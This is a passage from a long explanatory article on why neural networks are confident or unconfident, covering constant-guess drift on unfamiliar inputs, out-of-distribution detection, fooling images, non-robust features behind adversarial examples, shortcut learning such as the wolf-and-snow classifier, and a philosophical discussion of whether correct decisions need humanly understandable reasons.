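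The evidence from text is weaker than the rest. To make the shift larger, Kang and colleagues kept only the unfamiliar Amazon reviews that the network misclassified. Networks are usually less confident when they are wrong, even on familiar data, so this selection alone would move the predictions towards the constant guess. The Amazon network was the only transformer in the main experiments, so this problem also weakens the evidence about transformers.

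In tests on digits and CIFAR-10 pictures, the networks that predicted a margin of error gave wider margins as the inputs became less familiar. The constant-guess hypothesis implies this result. If unfamiliar inputs simply made all of a network's outputs smaller, the margins would have narrowed instead. With cross-entropy, the two explanations are hard to separate because small logits also produce low confidence.

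### Shrinking features

Kang and colleagues attribute this behavior to how each layer combines its weights and biases. A layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, then adds a set of constants b, the bias terms, which are the same for every input. After training, W responds strongly to the few directions in which the training features lie. The features of an unfamiliar input point partly in other directions, so multiplying them by W gives a smaller result. This reduction accumulates over the later layers until the constants dominate the output.

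A trained network's constants, such as its bias terms, encode the best guess it can make without using the input. Suppose 70% of a training set shows cats, 20% dogs and 10% rabbits, and the last layer's bias terms are the logarithms of these shares (−0.36, −1.61 and −2.30). For a clear photograph of a cat, the features might add 6 to the cat logit, which gives 99.9% confidence. If the features shrink to zero, softmax returns the original shares of 70%, 20% and 10%.

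When Kang and colleagues set the features at a late layer of real networks to zero, the output closely matched the best constant guess. They found similar patterns in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and in smaller networks with layer normalisation, batch normalisation or neither.

This also explains why both results can be true. Moving along a ray enlarges the features but keeps their proportions, so confidence rises. Rotating a digit or adding noise to a photograph breaks up the combination of features that the weights respond to, so confidence usually falls.

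A network's features do not always shrink when inputs differ from the training data. Adversarially altered digits produced larger features than the originals and predictions further from the constant guess. Kang and colleagues suggest that the search for an adversarial change aligns the features with the weights. Such changes can exploit non-robust features, which are patterns in the input that predict the label but that people don't notice.

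Another exception occurred without an attacker, when they added scattered noisy pixels to the photographs of faces. The features grew and the network predicted higher ages. They suspect that it had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, the noise acted as strong evidence of old age, even though the pictures were unlike any in the training set.

### Falling back on abstention

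A network that reverts to a constant guess can still make bad decisions, because the guess depends on the loss and the training data. Kang and colleagues tested this with a game in which a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 4 and abstaining earns 0. Answering therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining only when confidence is above 80%.

They trained a network on CIFAR-10 to predict the reward of each possible action, using squared error, and then had it take the action with the highest predicted reward. The best constant guess for an action is its average reward over the training images. With ten equally common classes, always giving the same answer earns on average

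0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5

Abstaining always earns 0, so a network that falls back on these averages will abstain, even though it was never trained on unfamiliar images or told what one is. As pictures of automobiles became noisier, the predicted rewards moved towards −3.5 and the network abstained more often.

On four datasets, the reward predictor increasingly outscored an ordinary classifier as the inputs became less familiar. This comparison favors the reward predictor, because the ordinary classifier always gave its most probable class and so almost never abstained. With a confidence threshold of 80%, it too would abstain as its predictions approached 10% per class. Kang and colleagues included a classifier with such a threshold as an upper limit on performance, but they calibrated it on the unfamiliar data, which gave it an unfair advantage. They also say that their method is probably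 not the best available.

Drift towards the constant guess makes a network cautious only if no single answer earns more than abstaining, on average, over the training data. Suppose 90% of the training images showed automobiles. The average reward for answering "automobile" would be 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−4) = 0.5, which is better than abstaining, so the network would call unfamiliar pictures automobiles. An ordinary classifier would do the same, because it would fall back on 90% confidence in "automobile", which is above the 80% threshold.

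### Unfamiliar inputs with familiar features

Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, asked how often each kind of failure occurs. They started from the observation that softmax confidence identifies unfamiliar images fairly well, even though many papers describe it as useless far from the training data. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a random familiar input gets higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one, so guessing scores 50%. In earlier work, softmax confidence had scored between 75% and 99%, and methods designed to do better typically added only 1 to 5 points.

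Their explanation resembles that of Kang and colleagues. A deep network acts as a filter that keeps the features useful for telling its classes apart and discards the rest. If z is the vector of final-layer features and w_k the weight vector of class k, the logit is

z_k = ‖w_k‖ ‖z‖ cos θ_k

where θ_k is the angle between the two vectors. An unfamiliar image usually gives a shorter z, which has the same effect as a higher temperature, or a z that doesn't point clearly towards any class. Training also tends to spread the class vectors evenly in different directions, which leaves room between them for low confidence.

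A test of the filter used a network trained on black-and-white digits of 9 by 9 pixels. Out of more than 100 million random patterns, those the network classified with the highest confidence all contained rough traces of digits.

They argue that the usual diagrams of the problem mislead people because they show only two input dimensions. In two dimensions there is little to filter, and the obvious way to make an input unfamiliar is to magnify it. A small colour photograph has about 3,000 input values and can be unfamiliar in many ways without any pixel leaving its normal range. It also isn't clear that a magnified input should count as unfamiliar, because a digit with brighter pixels is still the same digit.

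Pearce and colleagues then trained a ResNet-18 on each of five image datasets and used the other four as unfamiliar data. A score computed from the softmax probabilities distinguished familiar from unfamiliar images with an average AUROC of 88.4%. A score that measures how common an image's final-layer features are among the training images reached 92.6%. The 4.2-point gap comes mostly from unfamiliar images that get high confidence even though their features lie away from the training data, and partly from ambiguous training images that deserve low confidence. Pearce and colleagues attribute the remaining 7.4 points, the shortfall from a perfect 100%, to unfamiliar images that share their final-layer features with training images.

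| Training data | Points lost to confidence away from the data | Points lost to shared features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST (digits) | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.0 | 17.5 |
| Average | 4.2 | 7.4 |

Shared features therefore account for nearly two thirds of the shortfall on average, and for much more on colour photographs. On the two greyscale datasets, they account for the smaller share. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because they include all the error in estimating how common the features are.

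Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on only airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The features of dogs and cats overlapped heavily, because telling cats from airplanes and trucks doesn't require anything that separates cats from dogs. The dogs were therefore not far from the training data at the final layer, and a detector that measured distance from the training features had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

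### Transformers and pretrained models

Pretraining should reduce the overlap, because a network needs more varied features to tell many kinds of things apart. Pearce and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained EfficientNet separately on satellite images, cancer images, pets, flowers and beans. With the other four datasets as unfamiliar data, the softmax score averaged 99.5% and the score based on features reached nearly 100%, though some of these datasets, such as satellite images and flowers, are easy to tell apart.

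Li and colleagues tested two ResNets and two vision transformers, all trained on ImageNet. They trained a linear classifier on the networks' features, using labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which real detectors don't have. Even so, the classifier could not cleanly separate the two on the more difficult datasets. The researchers argue that larger models and more data do not fix this.

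Transformers for tabular data give some support to the idea that networks drift towards low confidence. TabPFN and TabICL, both pretrained on millions of synthetic tables, predict the labels of new rows from labelled rows in the input. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) briefly retrained the last part of such a model to contradict its own predictions on new rows while still predicting labelled ones correctly. These two aims conflict when the model is confident about the new rows. On nine of ten datasets, the conflict was weaker for rows from a shifted distribution. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the model being less certain about those rows. Their proof covers only extreme shifts, and its condition held on none of the ten datasets.

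Language models also seem to have a default. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (2025) reports that many models have a few final-layer features with extreme values for most inputs, and that these features raise the probability of common words. If a model had to make the same next-word prediction for every input, its best choice would be to give each word a probability equal to its overall frequency. The paper does not test whether models rely more on this default when the text is unfamiliar.

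In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested how Llama 2 7B, an open model from 2023, responds to unfamiliar questions. They expected the fine-tuned model to fall back on the constant guess that best fit the fine-tuning questions the pretrained model couldn't answer, rather than the one that best fit all the fine-tuning questions. In one experiment, they fine-tuned the model on multiple-choice questions. The right answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D for questions the pretrained model handled well, but the answers given for unfamiliar questions were always B or C, half of each. As new questions became less familiar, the fine-tuned model's predictions approached 50% B and 50% C.

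Developers can therefore choose a model's default output for unfamiliar inputs. When Kang, Wallace and colleagues trained a model with "I don't know" as the label for unfamiliar trivia questions, it gave that answer more often as new questions became less familiar. When they instead put the same number of "I don't know" labels on randomly chosen questions, the model gave that answer about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar ones.

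Rewards had a similar effect. A model trained with reinforcement learning on a multiple-choice test gained 2 points for a right answer and lost 3 for a wrong one. A random guess among four options therefore scored an average of 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75. When the model also lost 3 points for abstaining, guessing was better than abstaining, and it guessed more often as questions became less familiar. It abstained more often instead when abstaining lost no points.

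## Features that predict well but that people cannot recognise

A network can be confident because of patterns that a person wouldn't notice. During training, it can lower its cross-entropy loss by using any pattern that helps predict the labels, whether that is the shape of a cat's ears or a faint texture spread over thousands of pixels. If an image contains enough of such a pattern, the logit gap is large and the network is confident, even if people see only noise or a different object.

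### Images bred for confidence

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune evolved images by a process like natural selection. They randomly changed images in a population and kept a changed image whenever the network gave it higher confidence for some class than it had given any earlier image for that class. One version changed single pixels and produced images that looked like television static. The other changed a formula that computes each pixel's colour from its position, which produced regular patterns.

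Within 50 generations, every run with LeNet, trained on handwritten digits, produced unrecognisable images that the network classified as digits with at least 99.99% confidence. AlexNet, trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence over the 1,000 classes was 21.6%, although 45 classes reached 99%. Regular patterns reached a median confidence of 88.1% in 5,000 generations.

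Someone who knew a pattern's label could often see the reason for it. The "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. Many images repeated one element, and deleting some of the copies often lowered the confidence a little. AlexNet also gave the same label as GoogLeNet to 20.7% of the images bred on GoogLeNet, compared with about 0.1% expected by chance among 1,000 classes. Both networks had evidently learned some of the same local features, but not how the parts of an object fit together.

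Adding the fooling images to the training set as a separate class helped with ImageNet but not with digits. After 15 rounds of retraining on digits, new fooling images still reached 99.99% confidence. For ImageNet, a single round cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. The researchers suspect that regular patterns are easier to tell from photographs than from digits. The retrained ImageNet network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures, which people had made with the same kind of formula, into the new class. It had probably learned to detect images made with that kind of formula, so the protection may not extend to images made in other ways.

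### A twentieth of the pixels

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, looked for hidden evidence in real photographs. To find which pixels a network needs, they masked each pixel in turn with the average value, removed the one whose absence lowered the confidence least, and repeated this with the pixels that remained. They then took the smallest set that still kept the confidence above a threshold. (Testing every pixel is too slow for ImageNet, so there they used gradients to remove many at once.)

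Networks trained on CIFAR-10 needed, on average, fewer than 5% of an image's pixels, or about 50 out of 1,024, to classify it with 99% confidence. Four people shown images reduced to 5% of their pixels classified 19.2% correctly, compared with roughly 94% for people shown full images. Inception v3, an ImageNet network, needed 9.1% of the pixels for 90% confidence, and these were often near the border of the photograph. For a pizza, they showed the plate and the table, and for a traffic light, they showed the sky.

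This might only be overconfidence on strange, mostly blank inputs. To find out, Carter and colleagues trained new networks on the selected pixels alone and tested them on test images masked in the same way. The results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 were:

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full images | Full images | 95.2% |
| Full images | Selected 5% of pixels | 94.8% |
| Selected 5% | Selected 5% | 95.0% |
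| Full images | Random 5% | 10.1% |
| Random 5% | Random 5% | 51.3% |

Inception v3 reached 71.4% accuracy on ImageNet when trained and tested on a selected 10% of the pixels, compared with 77.5% for the network trained on full images.

Carter and colleagues conclude that the selected pixels are real statistical signals in the data. But the pixels were chosen by a network that had already seen each full image, including the test images, and it chose them to preserve its own answer. The positions of the remaining pixels can therefore reveal that answer, so the 95% result doesn't show that a new network could find 50 sufficient pixels in an untouched photograph. The random pixels give a safer estimate of how much a few pixels reveal, because their positions contain no information about the class. Accuracy on the random pixels is 51.3%, which is still five times what guessing would give.

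The selected pixels were also specific to one network. A second ResNet-18, which differed from the first only in its random starting weights, correctly classified just 25.8% of the first network's pixel sets. Many different sets of evidence are apparently enough to classify these photographs, and training doesn't determine which one a network will use.

The networks needed fewer pixels to reach the confidence threshold when they were wrong than when they were right. This is surprising because they were less confident in their wrong answers, so one would expect them to need more pixels. A confident prediction that depends on very little of the image may therefore be less trustworthy.

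### Training on labels that look wrong

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that hidden but predictive patterns also explain adversarial examples. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

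E[y · f(x)] > 0

It is robustly useful if the correlation stays positive even when an attacker picks the worst permitted change δ for each input:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

A feature is non-robust if it predicts the label on unaltered images but an attacker can remove or reverse its correlation with the label by slightly altering the image. Suppose one feature has a correlation of 0.9 with the label and an attacker can shift its value by 0.1. The correlation falls to 0.8 at worst, so the feature is robust. Another feature has a correlation of 0.6, but an attacker can shift its value by 1. Its correlation can fall to −0.4, so it points to the wrong class. Ordinary training uses both features, because the loss depends only on how well a feature predicts the labels of unaltered images.

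To test whether real photographs contain useful non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which nothing else could teach a network the right answers:

1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. They gave each training image a new label, either at random or by a fixed rule that moves every class to another one (all dogs become "cat", for instance).
3. They changed the pixels very slightly, until the network classified the image as its new label.
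4. They trained a second network from scratch on the altered images and the new labels.
5. They tested the second network on ordinary test images with their ordinary labels.

To a person, the images in the new training set look mislabelled. Yet after training on them, the second network correctly classified 63.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images when the labels were chosen at random and 43.7% when they followed the fixed rule. Guessing would give 10%, and normal training gave 95.3%. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, accuracy was 87.9% with random labels and 64.4% with the fixed rule, compared with 96.6% after normal training.

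The fixed rule excludes a less interesting explanation, that the network learns from slight shifts in robust features. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a robust feature that is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. With random labels, the feature's correlation with the new label starts at zero. If the attack can shift the feature by 0.1 towards the new label, the correlation becomes 0.1, and a network could learn from that. Under the fixed rule, which relabels all dogs as "cat" and all cats as "dog", the correlation starts at −1 and rises only to −0.9. A network that relied on this feature would get ordinary images wrong. The accuracy of 43.7% must therefore come from features that the small changes reversed.

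Three later papers repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10: *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019), *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021), and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026).

| Experiment | Accuracy, random labels | Accuracy, fixed rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ilyas and colleagues | 63.3% | 43.7% |
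| Nakkiran | not tested | 23.7% or 33.2%, depending on the attack |
| Springer and colleagues | 46.8% | 21.9% |
| Crawford and colleagues | 62.0% | 33.4% |

The effect is real, but its size depends a lot on the details. The original figure for the fixed rule is the highest of the group.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, suggested instead that the second network copies the first through its mistakes, a process called distillation. Ilyas and colleagues replied that the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures, so the second can't be copying the first's weights. It must be learning features from the first, and these must be useful on real photographs or the second network would fail the test.

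The experiment shows that ordinary photographs contain predictive patterns that a tiny change can reverse, and that a network can learn to classify from them. This explains how a network can be well calibrated on ordinary images and still be confidently wrong about an altered one. The pattern predicts the label on ordinary images, so high confidence is justified there, but the confidence stays high when an attacker reverses the pattern. The experiment doesn't measure how much of a normal network's accuracy comes from such patterns.

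### Blind spots of a single network

Not every adversarial example works this way. Nakkiran searched for changes that fool one network while ten others, trained separately on the same data, still give the right answer. These changes fooled the target 98.6% of the time but a freshly trained network only 0.8% of the time. A standard attack fooled them 99.6% and 52.1% of the time. When he used his examples in the mislabelling experiment, the second network got only 2.5% of ordinary images right. It gave the shifted label ("cat" for a dog, say) 75.9% of the time, because it had learned the visible content instead.

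He also built a task with no hidden patterns, in which a network must distinguish nearly black images from nearly white ones. He made 10% of the training labels wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple rule withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A ResNet-18 trained until it fitted the wrong labels changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01, but one trained for only one epoch was robust. Fitting noisy labels can therefore cause sensitivity to tiny changes as well as the overconfidence described earlier.

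Nakkiran also objects that the definition of a non-robust feature is empty. For any robust feature, one can invent another that agrees with it on all real data and differs only on altered inputs, so every dataset contains non-robust features by definition. This is a fair objection to the formal definition but not to the experiment, because the second network would learn nothing about real images from such an invented feature. Engstrom and colleagues accept that some adversarial examples are bugs, but they claim that fixing bugs won't be enough because others come from features that generalise.

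The 2026 paper by Crawford and colleagues measures how common each kind is. They train four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights and compare the copies' average output before and after the attack. If the output changes as much as it would between two real images of the two classes, the score is about 1, and the attack has changed features that all the networks use. If it hardly changes, the score is near 0, and the attack has found a blind spot of one network, which they call an adversarial bug. The table shows their results for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, counting only successful attacks:

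| Largest change per pixel value | Accuracy under attack | Scores below 0.10 | Scores below 0.10, with SAM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The weakest attacks mostly exploit blind spots, while attacks at 8/255, a common setting in this research, almost always change shared features.

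The last column is for sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that looks for weights where the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly. SAM removed many of the blind spots but did not increase the size of the change needed to alter the shared features. Adversarial training, which trains a network on correctly labelled adversarial examples, made the needed change about four times as large, so the two weaknesses need different remedies.

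Blind spots are also fragile. Crawford and colleagues took examples made by Nakkiran's method and applied the random crops, small rotations and colour changes used in training. After these changes, 86% went back to their original label, while 95% of standard adversarial examples kept the wrong one.

The score measures whether other networks respond to a change, not whether the pattern predicts anything in real photographs. A useful pattern that only one network had found would therefore count as a blind spot. Crawford and colleagues expect a continuum rather than two separate kinds.

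### Whether these features are real

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, argue that a real feature should be useful for more than predicting labels. They made images that contained mainly non-robust features and trained networks on them, using ordinary classification and three methods that need no labels: matching two altered copies of an image, filling in missing patches, and removing added noise. They then trained a simple classifier on what each network had learned and divided its accuracy by the accuracy obtained with natural images.

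On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.31 for non-robust features and 0.79 for robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset, the ratio for non-robust features was 0.65 under ordinary classification, but the lowest of the four was 0.13. Adversarial examples also transferred well between architectures trained on labels, but poorly between models trained in different ways. Li, Wang and colleagues therefore regard non-robust features as shortcuts specific to one way of training.

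The 2023 results narrow the original claim without refuting it. Ilyas and colleagues defined usefulness as correlation with the label, and the mislabelling experiment shows that correlation. It is also what matters for a classifier's confidence, which is a probability about labels. But the 2023 results make it doubtful that networks have discovered something deep about cats that people have missed.

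Springer and colleagues distinguish quirks of the dataset from small fragments of recognisable things, such as the texture of a dog's nose, and suggest that the features might be such fragments. A fragment like this is easy to alter and may look like noise on its own, but it appears in a photograph because the photograph shows a dog.

To test this, they ran the networks trained on wrong-looking labels, which should have learned only non-robust features, on test images rebuilt to contain only features that a robust network uses. If the two sets of features were unrelated, the networks trained with random labels should have scored at chance. On CIFAR-10 they scored 21% to 23% on the images rebuilt from adversarially trained networks, where chance is 10%. The networks trained with the fixed rule, for which robust features indicate the wrong class, scored 11% to 14%, barely above chance. On the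 nine-class ImageNet they reached 22% to 24%, where chance is 11%. At least some non-robust features therefore overlap with recognisable ones, though the CIFAR-10 results alone would be weak evidence.

This overlap helps settle a related dispute. Ilyas and colleagues had also built a training set from the features of an adversarially trained network, and reported that ordinary training on it produced a fairly robust network. Li, Wang and colleagues found little robustness under stronger attacks and concluded that the data alone can't explain the vulnerability. In Crawford and colleagues' version of the experiment, accuracy under attacks of 8/255 was 61.6% for the adversarially trained network and 2.0% for the network trained on its "robust" images. But most of the successful attacks on the second network changed shared features rather than exploiting blind spots. This is probably because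 the robust images still contained non-robust fragments, which the network learned again through ordinary training.

### Too many features for the space

Since 2025, several papers have looked for the cause inside the network. A layer with n neurons can represent more than n features, which is called superposition, if each feature is a direction in the layer's space and few are active at once. The directions can't all be at right angles, so activating one feature slightly activates others. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) argues that attackers exploit this interference. Suppose 50 features each overlap with the "cat" feature by 0.1. Activating one by 0.2 adds only 0.02 to "cat", which the network can ignore, but activating all 50 by 0.2 each adds 1.

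In small networks that had to store 100 features in 20 units, vulnerability generally rose as the features were packed more tightly, and adversarial training reduced the packing. Gorton and Lewis had no way to change superposition directly in a real network, so the evidence for ResNet-18 is indirect. A sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that tries to separate overlapping features, reconstructed the signals of more robust networks more accurately, which suggests that those networks had less superposition. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports a cleaner test on a network with enough room to store its features without compression, where all 1,000 attempted attacks failed at every size tried.

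On this account, the noise added to a picture of a dog slightly changes many unrelated features that happen to interfere with "cat", rather than hiding a picture of a cat in the image. Those features are useful in themselves, so a network trained on the altered images still learns something about real ones, which would also explain the mislabelling experiment.

The two explanations are compatible. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) describes an experiment with artificial data in which the researchers decided in advance which features were robust. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the non-robust ones. With fewer features to store, it needed less superposition.

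### Shortcuts that people can name

A network can also rely on a pattern that people see but consider irrelevant, such as snow behind a wolf. Snow differs from a non-robust feature because no imperceptible change to the pixels can remove it. Snow stops predicting the label when the photographs come from somewhere else, whereas a non-robust feature may keep working in new photographs and fail only when somebody alters it.

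The wolf example comes from *Why Should I Trust You?*, in which Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier to see whether people would notice. They picked 20 photographs so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, and trained a simple classifier on features from an early layer of a deep network. Many people who repeat the example wrongly say that the fault was discovered in a working system. Of 27 graduate students, 12 suspected the snow or the background after seeing ten predictions, and 25 did after seeing which parts of the image had mattered. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3.

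*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* quotes a 2017 article that presents the wolf classifier as an accident. It also traces the older story of a military network that learned to recognise the weather instead of tanks, but finds no original source, so the incident probably never happened.

Ribeiro and colleagues' paper describes a better documented case, although its text classifier was not a deep network. The classifier was trained to separate newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. It scored 94.0% on test posts from the same collection but 57.3% on web pages about the same subjects, because it had relied on message headers and authors' names. After the researchers removed many such clues by hand, the test score fell to 88.6% but accuracy on the web pages rose to 69.0%. In a separate test, three successive groups of online workers with no training in machine learning also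 improved the classifier by crossing out words that seemed irrelevant, which took each worker 3.6 minutes on average. This method would not work for non-robust features, because it depends on people recognising that a clue is irrelevant, as they easily can with a name in a message header.

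## Can a decision be right without a reason people understand?

Some researchers think a network that usually decides correctly doesn't need reasons that people understand, so it matters little that people can't recognise all the patterns it uses. Each of the argument's five steps has defenders, but none of the people named here makes the whole argument.

1. Training selects a function with a low average loss. Nobody disputes this. In Nautilus' *Artificial Intelligence Is Already Weirdly Inhuman* (2015), the researcher Solon Barocas explains that the computer then works with "rules that it has made", not rules that a programmer wrote.
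2. A low loss on held-out data means that the network's decisions are mostly correct. Engineers assume this whenever they choose a network by its test score. The philosopher Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, accepts such tests as evidence that a feature is useful for prediction.
3. The loss does not reward features that people can name, and some predictive features can't be named. Ilyas and colleagues hold the first half. For the second, the mathematician Stéphane Mallat says in Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* (2016) that "there are things we cannot verbalize". A good doctor takes 20 years to train, he argues, because books don't contain all the information.
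4. A correct decision therefore needs no reason that people understand. In the same article, the machine-learning researcher Pierre Baldi makes a similar point: people trust their brains all the time without knowing how they work.
5. A confident error is a case where such features mislead the network, and does not show that optimisation failed. Ilyas and colleagues take roughly this view of adversarial examples, though they accept that some are bugs.

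### What a low test loss guarantees

Premise 2 is true on familiar data, and the average loss there limits the error rate. If a classifier picks the wrong class, the correct class has a probability of at most 50%, so the loss on that example is at least −log 0.5, or 0.69. With an average loss of 0.1, the error rate can't exceed 0.1/0.69, or about 14%. Mistakes made with 99% confidence each have a loss of at least −log 0.01, or 4.6, so they can make up no more than 2.2% of the answers.

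These limits apply only to the distribution the held-out data came from. Suppose that after deployment, one input in 1,000 is of an unfamiliar kind, and the network gets every one of them wrong. If the held-out data contain no such inputs, the test won't reveal the problem. Even a representative test set of 10,000 examples would contain only about ten of them, which would lower the accuracy by about a tenth of a percentage point.

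In 1991 Dean Pomerleau, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon, trained a neural network to steer a Humvee by imitating his driving. According to Scientific American, the network seemed to work well until the vehicle approached a bridge and swerved, and Pomerleau had to grab the wheel. He later tested the network on many images and found that it had used the grass beside the road to tell which way the road went. Grass was a good guide on the roads where he trained the network, so most of its decisions there were correct. The argument that a decision can be right without a reason people understand is therefore weakest on unfamiliar inputs, where confident errors matter most.

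### Features that people can guess

An example from medicine makes Premise 3 easier to believe. Andrea Vedaldi, a computer scientist at Oxford, imagines a network trained on old mammograms labelled with which women later developed breast cancer. The network might learn markers that no doctor knows about, and could classify tissue as cancerous when it looks healthy to a doctor. A patient would then have to decide about surgery without knowing what her risk factor was. The roboticist Hod Lipson compares the situation to meeting aliens whose eyes detect a fourth primary colour, which they would struggle to explain to us.

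However, people can't always tell in advance which features they will find unrecognisable. For *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2018) ran eight experiments with about 200 people in each (400 in the last). They showed people images that had fooled networks and, in most of the experiments, asked them to guess the network's answer. The table gives the share of people, and the share of images, for which agreement with the network was better than chance.

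| Images | Choice | People above chance | Images above chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regular patterns | Network's label or a random one | 98% | 94% |
| Regular patterns | Network's first or second choice | 91% | 71% |
| Regular patterns | 48 labels | 88% | 79% |
| Regular patterns | 48 labels, asked only "What is this?" | 90% | 81% |
| Television static | Which of 8 images fits the label | 81% | 100% |
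| Altered digits | Which other digit the network chose | 89% | 73% |
| Photographs with a noisy patch | Network's label or a random one | 87% | 100% |
| Objects with an altered texture | Network's label or a random one | 83% | 78% |

The regular patterns and the static came from the evolved images of Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, who had called some of them totally unrecognisable.

Agreement can be above chance without being strong, though. In the first experiment, people agreed with the network 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They were also shown the possible labels, and Zhou and Firestone doubt that many could have named the objects without them. Preferring "bagel" to "pinwheel" as the label for an orange blob is also much weaker than being 99% confident that it is a bagel.

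Zhou and Firestone think this last difference explains much of the strangeness. People can say that a cloud looks like a dog without believing it is one. A classifier can't express this distinction because it has to choose from its list of labels. "Bagel" might be a reasonable answer to which label fits best, and the error would then come from reading it as a statement about what the picture shows.

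Their results don't extend to changes that people can't see. They doubt that anyone could find the gibbon in the altered panda image, even with only two labels to choose from, but they suspect this reflects the limits of human eyesight more than a difference in concepts. Imperceptible patterns like those Ilyas and colleagues studied therefore remain the better evidence for premise 3, since people can name many of the visible ones once somebody suggests a name.

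### Grue emeralds and lens flare

Should we expect a pattern that predicts well to keep doing so if people can't recognise it? Buckner connects this question to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who asked why past observations support some generalisations and not others. Call a thing "grue" if it is green before the start of 2040 or blue after it. Every emerald that anyone has examined is green, and therefore also grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the first predicts that emeralds will be green in 2041 and the second predicts that they will be blue.

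Whether a color word's definition includes a date depends on which words we start with, so the date in "grue" doesn't show that the word is artificial. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue before t, green after) could define green as "grue before t and bleen afterwards", which includes a date too. Goodman concluded that we prefer "green" only because it is entrenched in our habits of description.

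More than one function can fit a classifier's training data, and the data can't determine which one to trust on an unfamiliar input.

Willard Van Orman Quine answered Goodman by appealing to evolution. Ancestors who noticed useful similarities survived more often, so the similarities that strike us as natural probably track something reliable. This gives people some reason to trust "green", but no reason to distrust every feature they fail to notice, since evolution did not prepare anyone to predict, for example, how proteins fold. Quine expected mature sciences to gradually give up intuitive similarity and keep whatever worked in successful theories.

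Buckner's main contribution is to add a third category, the artefact, to signal and noise. An artefact is a pattern that predicts something but comes partly from the process that recorded or analysed the data. Lens flare in a photograph is a good guide to where the light source was, but there was no glowing disc in the scene. Similarly, a sum of smooth waves that approximates a sudden jump overshoots near it, and the overshoot shows accurately where the jump is but gives the wrong height. Buckner also recalls that flickering sunlight in a German forest used to give him a migraine aura, a jagged blind spot in his vision. The aura perfectly predicted that he was cycling through that forest, but it wasn't a feature of the forest.

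Some birds have an extra type of colour receptor and see contrasts in plumage that most people can't. These contrasts are real and may determine which mate a bird chooses. So a feature that people can't see could be either real or an artefact. Whether a feature counts as an artefact can also depend on the purpose. Lens flare is useful to someone trying to locate the sun but misleading to someone counting objects in the sky.

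Buckner proposes three ways to tell whether a feature reflects something in the world or is an artifact of the system processing the data. The first is to find the feature's source. Engineers traced checkerboard patterns in computer-generated images to the step size of one operation, and then reduced them. The second is to apply very different methods to the same data and see whether the feature reappears. The third is to change the feature and see whether anything else changes. For example, a pill that stops a migraine would remove the visual aura without changing the trees the person is looking at.

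The experiments by Li, Wang and colleagues on networks trained without labels are a partial version of the second test. They suggest that some non-robust features are artefacts of a particular way of training, though others transfer too widely for that to be the full explanation.

### A true pattern and a dangerous decision

Agreement between methods can also mislead, as a medical project from the mid-1990s shows. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, describe how researchers trained several kinds of model to predict whether a pneumonia patient would die. Hospitals would then admit patients at high risk and treat the others at home. On one dataset, neural networks reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is another name for AUROC, here comparing the predicted risks of patients who died with those of survivors.)

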